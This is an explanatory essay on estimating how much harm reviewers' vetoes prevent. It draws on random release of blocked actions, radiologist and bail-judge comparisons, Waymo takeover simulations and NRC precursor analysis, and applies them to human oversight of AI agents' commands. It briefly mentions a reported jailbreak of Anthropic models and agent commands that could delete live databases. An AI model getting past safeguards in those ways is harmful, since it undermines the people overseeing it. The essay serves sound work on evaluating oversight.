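Manapat suggests that a company's risk team might set a budget for fraud allowed on purpose, such as $10,000 a month. If the average fraud costs $100 and 80% of released payments are fraudulent, this would pay for about 125 releases. The resulting estimate of precision would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

The company that learns from a release may not be the one that bears the loss. When a cardholder disputes a payment, the business that made the sale normally loses the money. A payment company that released risky payments for research could refund those businesses, but cardholders would still have to notice the charges and dispute them.

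Random acceptance can also hurt the person it seems to favour. About 1,300 of the borrowers whom Monedo accepted without scoring fell at least three months behind on their loans. They had asked to borrow, but that is different from agreeing to an experiment on whether the lender should have refused them. In bail decisions, the people most at risk are possible victims, whom nobody can ask for consent in advance. A judge would also struggle to explain why a lottery had freed one defendant and not another with the same record.

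Blocking also harms people who did not consent to it. In the Stripe example, the 5% release let 1,000 genuine customers complete purchases that the software would otherwise have refused. When most vetoes are wrong and the harms are small, a random release may help more people than it hurts. An organisation can limit the damage by releasing only small payments, but it will then learn little about large ones.

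Criminals may also exploit a known release rate. If each blocked payment has an independent 5% chance of going through, a thief who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Making the random choice once per session instead of once per payment makes this harder, though a thief can start new sessions.

Some harms are too large to allow even once. Suppose one in ten of the commands that an overseer blocks would delete a live database. Releasing five of them would carry a 41% chance of losing at least one database, and would give only a very imprecise estimate of how often the overseer's blocks prevent harm. When such harms are much rarer, releasing a case is less dangerous, but it also provides less information. In the earlier example with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, 100 released cases would probably all turn out harmless, which would not show whether the overseer could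 recognise the rare harmful command.

If an organisation never releases the most dangerous cases, inverse-probability weighting cannot estimate their outcomes, because the method divides by each case's probability of release, which for these cases is zero. Dhama gives the example of a bank that blocks every payment to a high-risk type of merchant.

### Vetoes that somebody later lifts

When an overseer blocks an action and later allows it, the outcome can be observed without a deliberate experiment. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get approval before letting foreign nationals use its two newest AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026). A reported jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, had prompted the order. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government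 Just Set an AI Export Precedent* explains that Anthropic could not reliably screen users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) dates the withdrawal to 12 June and the models' return to 1 July.

People disagreed at the time about whether the block was justified. IAPP's *The Global Implications of the White House’s Export Controls on Anthropic* reports that officials considered findings from Amazon sufficient proof of a national security concern, while nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House to lift the restrictions. Looking at what happened after the models came back would not settle the argument, because conditions in July differed from those in June.

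Access returned in stages. About two weeks after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Lutnick wrote that he did so because "appropriate safeguards" were in place. If Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards since 12 June, safe use afterwards would show that the stronger version was safe, but not that the earlier one had been. The delay also gave Anthropic and its customers time to prepare for attacks using the reported jailbreak.

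Even if nothing had changed, a quiet period after access returned would be weak evidence, like the calm after the Year 2000 repairs. The block lasted 19 days. If open access carried a 10% chance of a serious attack in any 19-day period, the first 19 days after the return would still pass without one 90% of the time.

An attack after the return wouldn't prove that the veto was right either, because the attacker might have used a method that nobody knew in June. An attack that used the original jailbreak against unchanged safeguards would be the most informative result, because it would probably have worked three weeks earlier too.

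Lifted vetoes also differ from randomly released ones because overseers choose which to lift, and they tend to lift a veto when new information or precautions make the action look safer. If a colleague had refused the Terraform clean-up command, and the team had then corrected the laptop's configuration and run it, the command would have done no harm. An auditor who looked only at the outcome might have called the refusal unnecessary, even though it would have saved the course platform's live systems.

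A lifted veto is better evidence if the reason for lifting it had nothing to do with the danger. A court might overturn a ban because an official missed a filing deadline, or a temporary block might expire because the person responsible for renewing it was ill. If the action goes ahead unchanged soon afterwards, its outcome is a reasonable guide to what the veto prevented. An employer that records why each veto ended and what changed in the meantime can analyse these cases separately.

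## Comparing overseers who receive similar cases

Random release measures how much harm vetoes prevent, but it does some harm itself. Some workplaces already have similar evidence because they assign cases partly by chance. Hospitals often send an X-ray to whichever radiologist is on call, and some courts assign defendants to judges more or less at random. Every overseer then receives about the same share of harmful proposals. Some actions that a strict overseer would have blocked go to a lenient one, who approves them, and their outcomes show what the strict overseer would have prevented.

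### Subtracting missed harms

An overseer either blocks or approves each harmful proposal, so prevented harms and missed harms add up to all the harmful proposals. If S is the base rate, and we measure everything as a share of the proposals reviewed, then

prevented harms = S − missed harms

S is usually unknown, but it is the same for two overseers who draw from the same pool. Subtracting one overseer's equation from the other's removes it:

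prevented by A − prevented by B = missed by B − missed by A

This is why the skilled overseer in the five-overseer example, who missed 5 harms, must have prevented 14 more than the random blocker, who missed 19.

Every veto that did not prevent a harm was wrong, so we can then use the number of vetoes to calculate the difference in wrong vetoes. The skilled overseer and the random blocker both blocked 50 actions, but the skilled overseer prevented 14 more harms and so issued 14 fewer wrong vetoes. The overseer who blocks everything issued 950 more vetoes than the skilled overseer. Five of those prevented harms that the skilled overseer missed, and the other 945 were wrong.

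The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* points out that decision-makers may become too harsh because nobody sees the mistakes they make by being harsh. Comparing overseers who receive similar cases can show that one issued hundreds more wrong vetoes than another, although it cannot identify which vetoes were wrong.

The comparison works only for overseers who have made real decisions. Similarly, D'Amour explains that evaluators can estimate the difference between two AI systems that advise human decision-makers if both are in use.

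Random assignment makes the two pools alike only on average. The overseers missed 19 and 5 harms, and the difference of 14 has a margin of error of nearly 10, so the skilled overseer's true advantage could be from about 4 to 24 prevented harms per 1,000 proposals.

### Using a lenient overseer to estimate the base rate

An employer needs a value for S to work out how many harms an overseer prevented in total, rather than how many more they prevented than a colleague. The employer can get this value from the record of an overseer who approves everything. In the example, all 20 harmful proposals that this overseer received went ahead and did harm, so S is 2%.

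If no overseer approves everything, the one with the fewest vetoes gives the tightest limits on S. S is at least the share of proposals that this overseer approved and that did harm, and at most that share plus the overseer's veto rate. It reaches the upper limit only if every veto prevented a harm. The overseer who blocked two certain cases missed 18 harms, so between 18 and 20 of every 1,000 proposals are harmful. The skilled overseer missed 5, and so must have prevented between 13 and 15, a much narrower range than that overseer's own record allowed.

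These limits do not account for chance variation, which matters when each overseer reviews only 1,000 proposals. Obtaining them also meant that the organisation suffered the 18 harms the lenient overseer let through.

### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, applied this reasoning to pneumonia. They studied 4,663,840 chest X-rays that 3,199 radiologists read for emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration between 1999 and 2015. Patients diagnosed with pneumonia usually received antibiotics, after which doctors often could not tell whether they had had it. Patients who went home with untreated pneumonia developed clearer symptoms, so the researchers counted a miss when a patient who had left without a diagnosis received one within the next ten days.

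Doctors had ordered many of the X-rays for reasons other than suspected pneumonia, such as a broken rib. Chan and colleagues estimated that about a third of the patients had no real chance of a pneumonia diagnosis, and adjusted for them. Among the rest, moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile for diagnoses to one at the 90th raised the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile for misses to one at the 90th raised the chance of going home with undiagnosed pneumonia from 0.2% to 1.8%.

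The researchers set limits on the share of patients with pneumonia by dividing radiologists into ten groups by diagnosis rate and keeping only the values that fitted every group. This left a range of 1.5% to 7.4%, and they estimated 5.1% with a fuller statistical model. The share assumed does not affect the difference between two radiologists' prevented harms, but it greatly affects the catch rate calculated for each one. A radiologist who misses pneumonia in 1% of all patients catches 80% of cases if the true share is 5.1%, but only 33% if it is 1.5%.

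Chan and colleagues then tested whether all the radiologists were equally skilled. Suppose they all ranked X-rays in the same order of suspicion and differed only in how suspicious an X-ray had to be before they diagnosed pneumonia. A radiologist who diagnosed ten more patients per thousand than a colleague would diagnose everyone the colleague would have, plus the next ten on the list. Between zero and ten of those extra patients would have pneumonia, and the number of misses would fall by that many. A plot of misses against diagnoses would therefore have a slope between −1 and 0.

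The actual slope was 0.291, with a standard error of 0.031. On average, radiologists who made 100 more diagnoses missed about 29 more cases of pneumonia. Since they had similar patients, those who diagnosed more must have found fewer of the real cases while treating more people who were well. Differences in how readily they diagnosed pneumonia alone cannot produce this pattern, so the radiologists must have differed in skill.

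Two of the five overseers show the same pattern on a small scale. The random blocker issued 48 more vetoes than the overseer who blocked two certain cases, yet missed one more harm. If this held over far more proposals, an employer could conclude that the random blocker was worse at recognising danger, even without knowing which vetoes were right.

### Separating skill from caution

Chan and colleagues used a model much like signal detection theory to estimate how much the radiologists differed in skill and how much they differed in caution. The model measures skill by the correlation between a radiologist's impression and the true severity of the patient's condition. The correlation averaged 0.85 and ranged from 0.76 at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 0.93 at the 90th.

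On average, radiologists behaved as if a missed case were 6.71 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. At that ratio, they should diagnose pneumonia when its probability exceeds 1 / (1 + 6.71), or about 13%. The ratio varied little among radiologists, from 5.60 at the 10th percentile to 7.91 at the 90th. It is inferred from how radiologists acted, so it may differ from how much worse a missed case really is. A radiologist with mistaken beliefs about their own skill could also appear to weigh the errors unusually.

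The researchers then simulated what would happen if radiologists differed in only one respect. Giving everyone the same skill reduced the variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and in miss rates by 78%. Having everyone weigh the two errors the same way reduced the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and had no significant effect on miss rates.

More skilled radiologists tended to be older and to read more chest X-rays. They also spent longer on their reports but wrote shorter ones, which suggests that effort contributes to skill. The rank of their medical school made little difference.

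### Why one veto rate for everyone can do harm

When veto rates differ widely, setting a single rate for all overseers could help if they differed only in caution. But when a missed harm is much worse than a wrong veto, an overseer who finds it hard to tell harmful cases from harmless ones should often block more. In SIEPR's *Missed diagnoses*, a news article from the Stanford institute where Chan and Gentzkow are senior fellows, Gentzkow explains that some doctors diagnose many patients because "they just aren't sure".

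Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 proposals are harmful and that a missed harm is 50 times as bad as a wrong veto. The skilled overseer, with a d′ of about 2.5, should block about 125 proposals. A less skilled colleague, with a d′ of 1, should block about 320 and would catch 14 of the 20 harmful ones. If a manager made the colleague block only 125, they would catch fewer than 9. That would avoid about 190 wrong vetoes but let through more than 5 additional harmful proposals, which is as bad as about 270 wrong vetoes.

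Chan and colleagues simulated making all radiologists diagnose at the same rate. This reduced unnecessary diagnoses but increased missed ones, and left patients worse off overall. Letting each radiologist use the best threshold for their skill helped only slightly. Combining two radiologists' impressions helped much more, closing 35% of the gap between current performance and perfect diagnosis. Pairing probably couldn't achieve more than this, because the simulation assumed that the two radiologists' errors were unrelated.

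### From diagnoses to vetoes

A diagnosis corresponds to a veto because it hides the outcome that would have followed without it.

| Emergency department | Overseer's queue |
|---|---|
| Patient with pneumonia gets a diagnosis | Prevented harm |
| Patient without pneumonia gets a diagnosis | Wrong veto |
| Patient goes home with undiagnosed pneumonia | Missed harm |
| Patient without pneumonia goes home undiagnosed | Correct approval |

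Radiologists are not an exact match for overseers who can veto an action. A correct diagnosis prevents harm only if the treatment works, whereas a veto stops the action itself. Radiologists also share the decision with the physician who ordered the X-ray, so the study measured each radiologist's effect on a joint decision and could not isolate what the radiologist alone would have decided.

The biggest practical difference is how cases reach the overseer. A developer who uses a coding agent normally reviews only that agent's commands. Two developers with different projects may face very different dangers, which would make their missed harms impossible to compare. An employer could make comparison possible by sending similar requests to a shared queue and having a computer assign each one to a reviewer at random.

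### Comparing judges with a rule

Judges who decide on bail differ greatly in how many defendants they release. In the court data behind *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017), some judges released more than 90% of defendants and others only 50%. *The Selective Labels Problem* used such differences in a method called contraction, which compares human decision-makers with a statistical model that predicts risk.

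Suppose a lenient judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 900 defendants, of whom 110 fail to appear in court. A strict judge hears 1,000 similar cases and releases 700 defendants, of whom 80 fail to appear. Contraction tests whether the model could have chosen 700 people better than the strict judge did:

1. Start with the 900 defendants whom the lenient judge released, because their outcomes are known.
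2. Rank them by the model's prediction of risk.
3. Remove the 200 with the highest predicted risk, which leaves 700, the same number that the strict judge released.
4. Count how many of those 700 failed to appear.

If 50 of the 700 defendants failed to appear, the model would have reduced failures to appear from 80 to 50 while jailing the same number of people. All 700 outcomes were observed, so nobody has to guess how a jailed defendant would have behaved.

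The result reflects decisions by both the lenient judge and the model, since the judge chose the first 100 people to jail and the model chose the next 200. The model might have released some of the judge's 100, and contraction cannot show how those defendants would have behaved. It also cannot test a policy that releases more than 90% of defendants, because no judge in the example was that lenient. The estimate depends heavily on the lenient judge's caseload, so it will be noisy if that judge heard few cases.

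An employer could use contraction to test whether a strict overseer does better than a simple automatic rule. The employer would take the actions the most lenient overseer approved, remove those the rule rates most dangerous until the total number blocked matched the strict overseer's, and count the remaining harms. If fewer remained than the strict overseer missed, the strict overseer's judgement would add little.

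In 2018, Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges' bail decisions with the predictions of a machine-learning model. In one simulation, following the model reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. According to Chan and colleagues, Kleinberg's team also found that when lenient judges released more people, crime rose by about as much as if the judges had chosen the extra people at random. The strict judges' extra vetoes therefore seem to have been little better targeted than the random blocker's.

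*Simple rules for complex decisions* suggests that a complicated model may be unnecessary. Judges released 69% of defendants without requiring bail money, and 13% failed to appear. A rule based on a simple risk score would have released 84%, and an estimated 14% would have failed to appear. The 14% is a prediction because the rule would release people whom the judges had held, and nobody observed how those people would have behaved. Judges' decisions often had little to do with the risk that a defendant would not return. They released about half of the young defendants who had failed to appear at least four times, and about half of the older defendants who had failed to appear once.

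### Judges who override an algorithm

Some courts give judges an algorithm's recommendation but let them override it, much as many organisations expect people to oversee AI. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured whether such overrides helped in a large mid-Atlantic US city. They defined misconduct as failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime before trial.

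The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct would have followed if the algorithm had released the 70% with the lowest risk scores. This separates judgement from leniency. A judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does but releases more of them will get exactly the algorithm's result at that higher rate, while one who ranks them differently will do better or worse than the algorithm, depending on whose ranking is more accurate.

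Judges had jailed some of the people whom the algorithm would have released, so no one could observe how those people would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues estimated this by comparing judges who had similar defendants. Suppose that among defendants below a certain risk score, judges who release 80% see misconduct from 10% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it from 11%. Extending a line through these two points gives an estimate of 12% if judges released everyone in the group. The researchers repeated this calculation for many risk scores. They got similar results when they drew the line in different ways, and when they extended it only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate and set limits on the possible misconduct of the remaining defendants.

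On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The skilled judges were spread evenly across the range of release rates, so an employer could not have identified them by their veto rates. Age, politics and experience were little help either, although the skilled judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Even with good data, an employer who promoted the top tenth on one year's results would probably promote some judges who had just been lucky.

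The skilled and unskilled judges used the recorded facts in similar ways, so they seem to differ in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues tested this by building a second algorithm that predicted each group's decisions from the recorded facts alone. The skilled judges' actual decisions were better than the predicted ones, which suggests that they noticed something useful in the courtroom. The unskilled judges' actual decisions were worse than the predicted ones, so the extra information was making their decisions less consistent without making them more accurate. In a survey, unskilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources.

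Unskilled judges also overreacted to recent events. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent offence while awaiting trial, they jailed more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. Misconduct at a given release rate did not detectably change. Reviewers of AI agents might react the same way after a widely reported accident, and a sudden rise in their vetoes would not show that they had become better at spotting danger.

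### When the data give only a range

Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, examine how much such comparisons can establish in theory. They regard contraction as a heuristic and treat the choice of decision-maker as an instrumental variable, which affects the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. An exact answer requires a further condition, which they consider too strong for most real situations. Roughly, the extra cases that lenient decision-makers approve must be as dangerous as other cases that look the same on file.

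The five overseers show why this condition is so demanding. If it holds, an employer can calculate the base rate by dividing the difference in two overseers' missed harms by the difference in their approvals. The overseer who approves everything approved 50 more actions than the random blocker and missed one more harm, which gives 1/50, or 2%. This is correct because the random blocker's vetoes had nothing to do with danger. Replacing the random blocker with the skilled overseer gives 15/50, or 30%, which is far too high because it is the share of the skilled overseer's vetoes that prevented harm. The calculation finds the base rate only if the stricter overseer has no skill at choosing what to block.

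When the condition fails, Chen and colleagues calculate a range of possible answers. Ashesh Rambachan and colleagues have developed similar ranges for evaluating how well algorithms predict outcomes when decision-makers may know things that the data omit. In separate work, Rambachan devised a test for systematic prediction errors that works even if nobody knows how decision-makers weigh different mistakes, and estimated that at least 20% of judges in New York City made such errors about which defendants would fail to appear in court.

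A range may still be enough to choose between two overseers. An employer can work out from the records of the skilled overseer and the random blocker alone that between 19 and 55 of every 1,000 proposals are harmful. The skilled overseer therefore prevented between 14 and 50 harms, and the random blocker between 0 and 36. These ranges overlap, but the same unknown base rate determines both figures, so the skilled overseer is 14 harms ahead whatever that rate is.

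*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* uses a similar idea to judge whether an algorithm treats two groups accurately and fairly. In some cases, its method can produce an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been. An organisation could then justify replacing a decision rule without knowing how the blocked cases would have turned out.

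### When overseers receive different cases

All these comparisons can be badly wrong if some overseers receive more harmful proposals than others. Suppose a manager sends the hardest cases to the skilled overseer, so that 40 of that overseer's 1,000 proposals are harmful instead of 20. The skilled overseer catches 75% of these, preventing 30 harms and missing 10. The random blocker, with 20 harmful proposals, still prevents 1 and misses 19. Subtracting the skilled overseer's missed harms from the random blocker's gives an estimate that the skilled overseer prevented 9 more harms, but the true difference is 29.

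Employers can check the recorded facts for differences between overseers' cases. Chan and colleagues compared radiologists' patients on 77 characteristics of the patient and the order, after allowing for the hospital and the time of the visit. Together, these characteristics strongly predicted whether a patient received a diagnosis, with a test statistic of 608, where about 1 would mean no connection. They were much more weakly related to whether the patient's radiologist diagnosed often, with a statistic of 2.28.

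That small imbalance may have arisen because, in some hospitals, certain radiologists read chest X-rays only when the regular radiologists were unavailable. Chan and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis in 44 of the 104 local units, where patients' ages did not differ significantly between radiologists. Other patient characteristics were also well balanced in those units, and the slope between diagnoses and misses was even steeper, at 0.344. Differences between patients are therefore unlikely to explain the main result.

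Shift patterns can create larger imbalances. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) notes that people who answer a child-abuse hotline at night or on weekends may receive very different calls than their colleagues do. An employer should compare them only with others on the same shift.

### Missed harms that stay hidden

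Subtraction also requires the company to discover missed harms. If it discovers only half of each overseer's missed harms, the skilled overseer's advantage over the random blocker will appear to be 7 instead of 14. If the share differs between overseers, the ranking may be wrong. For example, if the company discovers all 5 of the skilled overseer's missed harms but only 5 of the random blocker's 19, the two will look equally good.

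Chan and colleagues could see a missed case only if the patient returned to a veterans' facility and a doctor there recognised the pneumonia. They got similar results when they looked only at patients who relied heavily on these facilities, and when they counted only cases serious enough for a hospital stay.

They also had the opposite problem, because some patients caught pneumonia after a correct all-clear. They estimated that 2.6% of patients without detectable pneumonia at the first visit later developed it and received a diagnosis. This is higher than the estimated miss rate of a radiologist at the 90th percentile, so simply counting returning patients would have greatly exaggerated the radiologists' mistakes. Similarly, if a database fails the day after an overseer approves a change to it, an employer needs to know whether the change caused the failure.

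Some harms are missing from the records because the organisation measures something narrower. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe hotline workers who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The algorithms that assist them predict whether authorities will remove a child from the home, but many children at risk need help without being removed. The workers treated as high-risk some cases that a model trained on removals did not. A worker who correctly spotted such a case would seem overcautious if judged by removals alone. An overseer whose vetoes prevented harms that the employer doesn't count would seem overcautious too.

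### How many cases a comparison needs

The radiologists read nearly 1,500 X-rays each on average, and pneumonia was fairly common. Most overseers see harm much less often. Suppose that 1 proposal in 10,000 is harmful, and an employer wants to distinguish an overseer who catches 75% of harmful proposals from one who approves everything. Each must review about 90,000 proposals before the expected gap in missed harms is twice its standard error. At 100 proposals a day, that would take about four years, during which the overseer who approves everything would miss about nine harms.

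Pooling results helps an employer compare groups. A company could randomly assign proposals to reviewers who have and haven't taken a new training course, then add up each group's missed harms. It would learn whether the course worked long before it could rank individual reviewers.

### What colleagues submit to a strict overseer

A strict overseer may prevent harm without blocking anything. If colleagues expect a refusal, they may check a command more carefully, drop a risky plan or wait until someone more lenient is on duty. The proposals submitted then depend on who is reviewing them.

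Suppose colleagues would normally submit 20 harmful proposals in every 1,000, but hold back 12 of them when a strict overseer is on duty. The strict overseer blocks 6 of the remaining 8 and misses 2. Colleagues hold nothing back from the random blocker, who receives all 20, blocks 1 and misses 19. Subtracting the misses gives a difference of 17 harms, but the strict overseer's vetoes prevented only 5 more harms than the random blocker's.

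The strict overseer's reputation prevented the other 12 harms if colleagues gave up the dangerous plans, but none of them if colleagues took the same plans to another overseer who approved them. The record of the strict overseer's own decisions would be the same in either case.

Deterrence can also do harm, because a colleague who expects a refusal may abandon useful work. No veto appears in the log, so the overseer gets no blame for the loss.

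In the radiology study, physicians decided which patients to X-ray before the hospital assigned a radiologist, so it was harder to tailor their requests to whoever would read the scans. An employer can likewise assign the reviewer only after a proposal has entered the queue. But everyone will then prepare for a typical reviewer, and a strict overseer who makes the whole team more careful will also reduce the number of harmful proposals that reach lenient colleagues. Comparing overseers by the harms they missed would give the strict one no credit for this.

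To measure deterrence, an employer would have to vary the strictness of review for whole teams. It could choose some teams at random, tell them that their proposals will face stricter review, and compare their total harm and useful work completed with those of the other teams. The comparison would reflect the effects of plans that people dropped as well as those that an overseer blocked.

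## Simulating what the blocked action would have done

Comparing overseers can show how many more harms one of them prevented, but not which vetoes prevented them. A simulation estimates what a single blocked action would have done. Unlike releasing blocked actions at random, it puts nobody at risk, but its accuracy depends on how well the model represents events that never happened.

### Waymo's safety drivers

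When Waymo was testing its self-driving cars, most had a trained driver behind the wheel who could take over from the software at any time. A takeover resembles a veto because it stops the software from doing what it was about to do. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) estimates what would have happened without the takeovers, using data from just over 6.1 million miles of driving near Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all from 2019. Waymo has long since replaced that software, but the study remains a clear early example of the method.

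Waymo's engineers analysed each takeover as follows:

1. They gave the software the car's recorded position, direction, speed and acceleration at the moment of the takeover, along with the sensor recordings, and simulated how the car would have continued. They used the version that the car was running that day, because Waymo had used these incidents to improve later versions.
2. They checked whether the simulated car would have occupied the same space as another road user, assuming that everyone else moved as they really did.
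3. If so, they replaced the other road user's recorded movements with a model of how a person would have reacted, for example by braking after a short delay.
4. They checked again for contact, and estimated its severity from the speed, the angle and what the car hit.

Without the third step, the simulation would predict collisions that people would easily have avoided. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that slows for a pedestrian who does not intend to cross. The safety driver takes over and keeps going, so the vehicle behind never needs to brake. In the simulation, the car slows down and the vehicle behind repeats its recorded motion, driving straight through the car when a real driver would probably have braked.

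Waymo's cars had 20 real contacts with vehicles, cyclists or pedestrians, and the simulations produced 27 more that takeovers had avoided. Takeovers made two of the real contacts milder. Schwall and colleagues count these two by their simulated severity, so they report 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts. One real contact involved a car with nobody behind the wheel. Safety drivers were present for the other 46 real and simulated contacts, and they avoided 27 of them, or 59%.

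This catch rate probably understates the drivers' skill. In 14 of the 18 actual contacts, another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo car, often while it was stopped, and a safety driver could have done little to prevent that. But 14 of the 15 collisions with crossing or turning vehicles happened only in simulation.

### Why most takeovers prevented nothing

More than 99.9% of takeovers would not have led to contact. If the 29 simulated contacts were less than 0.1% of all takeovers, the drivers must have taken over more than 29,000 times, or at least once every 210 miles.

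This is consistent with the drivers having avoided 59% of contacts. Few interventions prevent harm when harm is rare, as with the skilled overseer's vetoes, and intervening early further lowers the share that do.

Intervening early makes sense when a needless takeover only interrupts automated driving for a few seconds. If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as that interruption, the best threshold for taking over is about a 0.01% chance of a collision, so a driver who takes over at 0.1% is right to do so. A manager who told drivers to raise the share of their takeovers that prevent collisions would be asking them to wait until the danger was more obvious, when they would have less time to avoid it.

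With 29,000 takeovers, Waymo's drivers avoided about one contact for every 1,100, so the takeovers did more good than harm overall if a contact was more than 1,100 times as bad as a needless takeover. That is likely for the five simulated collisions severe enough to set off an airbag, but less obvious for the 16 in which Waymo expected no injury. Even if the average takeover was worthwhile, some drivers may have intervened when there was almost no risk.

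However, most takeovers were not really vetoes. Schwall and colleagues say only a "tiny fraction" were for safety reasons, but do not give the number. If the fraction was 1%, and those takeovers included all the ones that prevented or softened a contact, up to one safety takeover in ten was necessary. A similar calculation for other overseers should leave out the actions they blocked for reasons unrelated to danger.

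The simulations are much less useful for judging individual drivers. With a safety driver present, the cars had a real or simulated contact about once every 130,000 miles. A driver who covered 25,000 miles a year would have one roughly every five years, so Waymo could not have ranked its drivers by the collisions they prevented.

### Weaknesses of the simulations

A simulation's result can depend on a guess about what one person would have done. In the only simulated head-on collision, a car travelling the wrong way at night hit the Waymo car, which had stopped in its lane, at 29 miles per hour. The analysts assumed that the other driver would not have swerved, because the driving suggested impairment or exhaustion. This assumption is reasonable, but if it is wrong, there may have been no collision for the takeover to prevent.

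The procedure may also miss collisions. Engineers used the model of human reactions only after the first check had found an overlap, so the model could remove a predicted contact but could not add one to a case that had passed the first check. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some of the cases they cleared might have ended in a collision, for instance if another driver had been distracted.

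Each simulation also predicted a single response, although real drivers' reaction times vary. This can badly distort the total when many takeovers each carry a small risk. Suppose 30 takeovers each had a 90% chance of preventing a collision, and another 10,000 each had a 0.5% chance. On average, they would prevent 77 collisions (27 + 50), but a model that reports only the most likely outcome for each takeover would count 30. Schwall and colleagues chose single predictions because they were simpler and more transparent, and suggest using probabilities as an improvement.

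The simulations covered only the few seconds after a takeover. The short window makes the model of other people more credible, because a driver who is about to crash can do little except brake or swerve. But it leaves out later events, such as a second collision. Schwall and colleagues argue that this omission matters little because in 99% of police-reported collisions between vehicles in similar areas, there was no later impact or it was no worse than the first. A short simulation would still miss slower harms, such as a stationary car delaying an ambulance.

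Finally, Waymo assessed its own software with its own proprietary model of human behaviour. A company that wants to show its software is safe has a reason to predict few collisions, which would also understate how many the safety drivers prevented. A department that wants to keep its reviewers would have the opposite incentive. Outsiders could question particular assumptions using the diagrams Waymo published of the most serious cases, but they could not rerun the simulations with different assumptions.

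### How close a reactor came to an accident

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates how likely an event at a power plant was to damage the reactor's core, even if the event did no harm, rather than giving a yes-or-no verdict. It set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme to do this in 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island (National Academy of Engineering, *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management*, 2004). The programme has since analysed more than 900 precursors, dating back to 1969 (NRC, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events*, 2025).

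Analysts start with an event tree, a branching diagram in which each safety system either works or fails. They treat the failures that occurred as certain. Equipment that worked generally keeps its usual probability of failing, because it could have failed. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance of that sequence, and adding up the branches that end in core damage gives the total chance of core damage. For example, if a plant loses power from the grid and its two backup generators each have a 2% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in 2,500, or higher if a single cause, such as debris in the cooling water, can disable both.

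The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out three thresholds:

| Probability of core damage | NRC's label |
|---|---|
| At least 1 in 1,000,000 | Precursor |
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor |
| At least 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor |

For events that shut down a reactor, the lowest threshold can be higher than one in a million, which keeps routine shutdowns off the list. If equipment was out of order but nothing else went wrong, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

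On 10 August 2020, a storm with gusts of up to about 130 miles per hour cut all six of the Duane Arnold plant's connections to the grid. The reactor shut down automatically, and two diesel generators powered its safety equipment for about 25 hours. Debris clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling water supply, but operators opened a bypass around it, and the core was not damaged.

In *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho*, Hunter (2021) put the probability of core damage at 8 in 10,000, more than 400 times the threshold for that plant. About 35% of the risk came from a scenario in which both generators and two cooling systems fail and nobody restores power within half an hour.

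In slides titled *Duane Arnold Energy Center Loss of Offsite Power Due to Derecho*, the plant's operator said there was "never an impact to public health or safety". The NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* rated the event's risk as comparatively high, although the emergency systems kept working and inspectors found no violations. These statements are compatible because the operator described what happened, while the NRC described what could have happened.

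An employer could score vetoes the same way. An overseer who blocks 100 actions, each with a 3% chance of harm, would get credit for preventing three harms, and nobody would need to know which three. An overseer who approved them would be held responsible for three missed harms, however many occurred. This would stop evaluators from treating a lucky approval as a success, as people tend to do with near-misses.

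An analyst would have to compare the probability of core damage with and without the bypass to credit the operators who bypassed the strainer. Hunter does not report that comparison and notes that the generator might have kept running with the strainer clogged. The bypass may therefore have been unnecessary, but it took little effort, and operators completed it within 15 minutes.

These probabilities are uncertain even for reactors, where engineers have decades of data on equipment failures. Hunter's 90% range for Duane Arnold runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. If operators were five times as likely to make mistakes with the portable backup equipment, the estimate would rise to 1.9 in 1,000, which would make the event a significant precursor. Few employers have comparable records of how often an AI agent's commands do harm, so their estimates would be even less certain.

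From 2015 to 2024, the programme identified 74 precursors, but just two of them, including Duane Arnold, accounted for about 65% of the total risk (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). Most of an overseer's value may similarly come from a handful of vetoes, which a simple count would hide. A quick first check can help an employer find those vetoes. In 2024, the NRC's programme screened out 141 of the 165 reports it received from plants, leaving 24 to analyse further.

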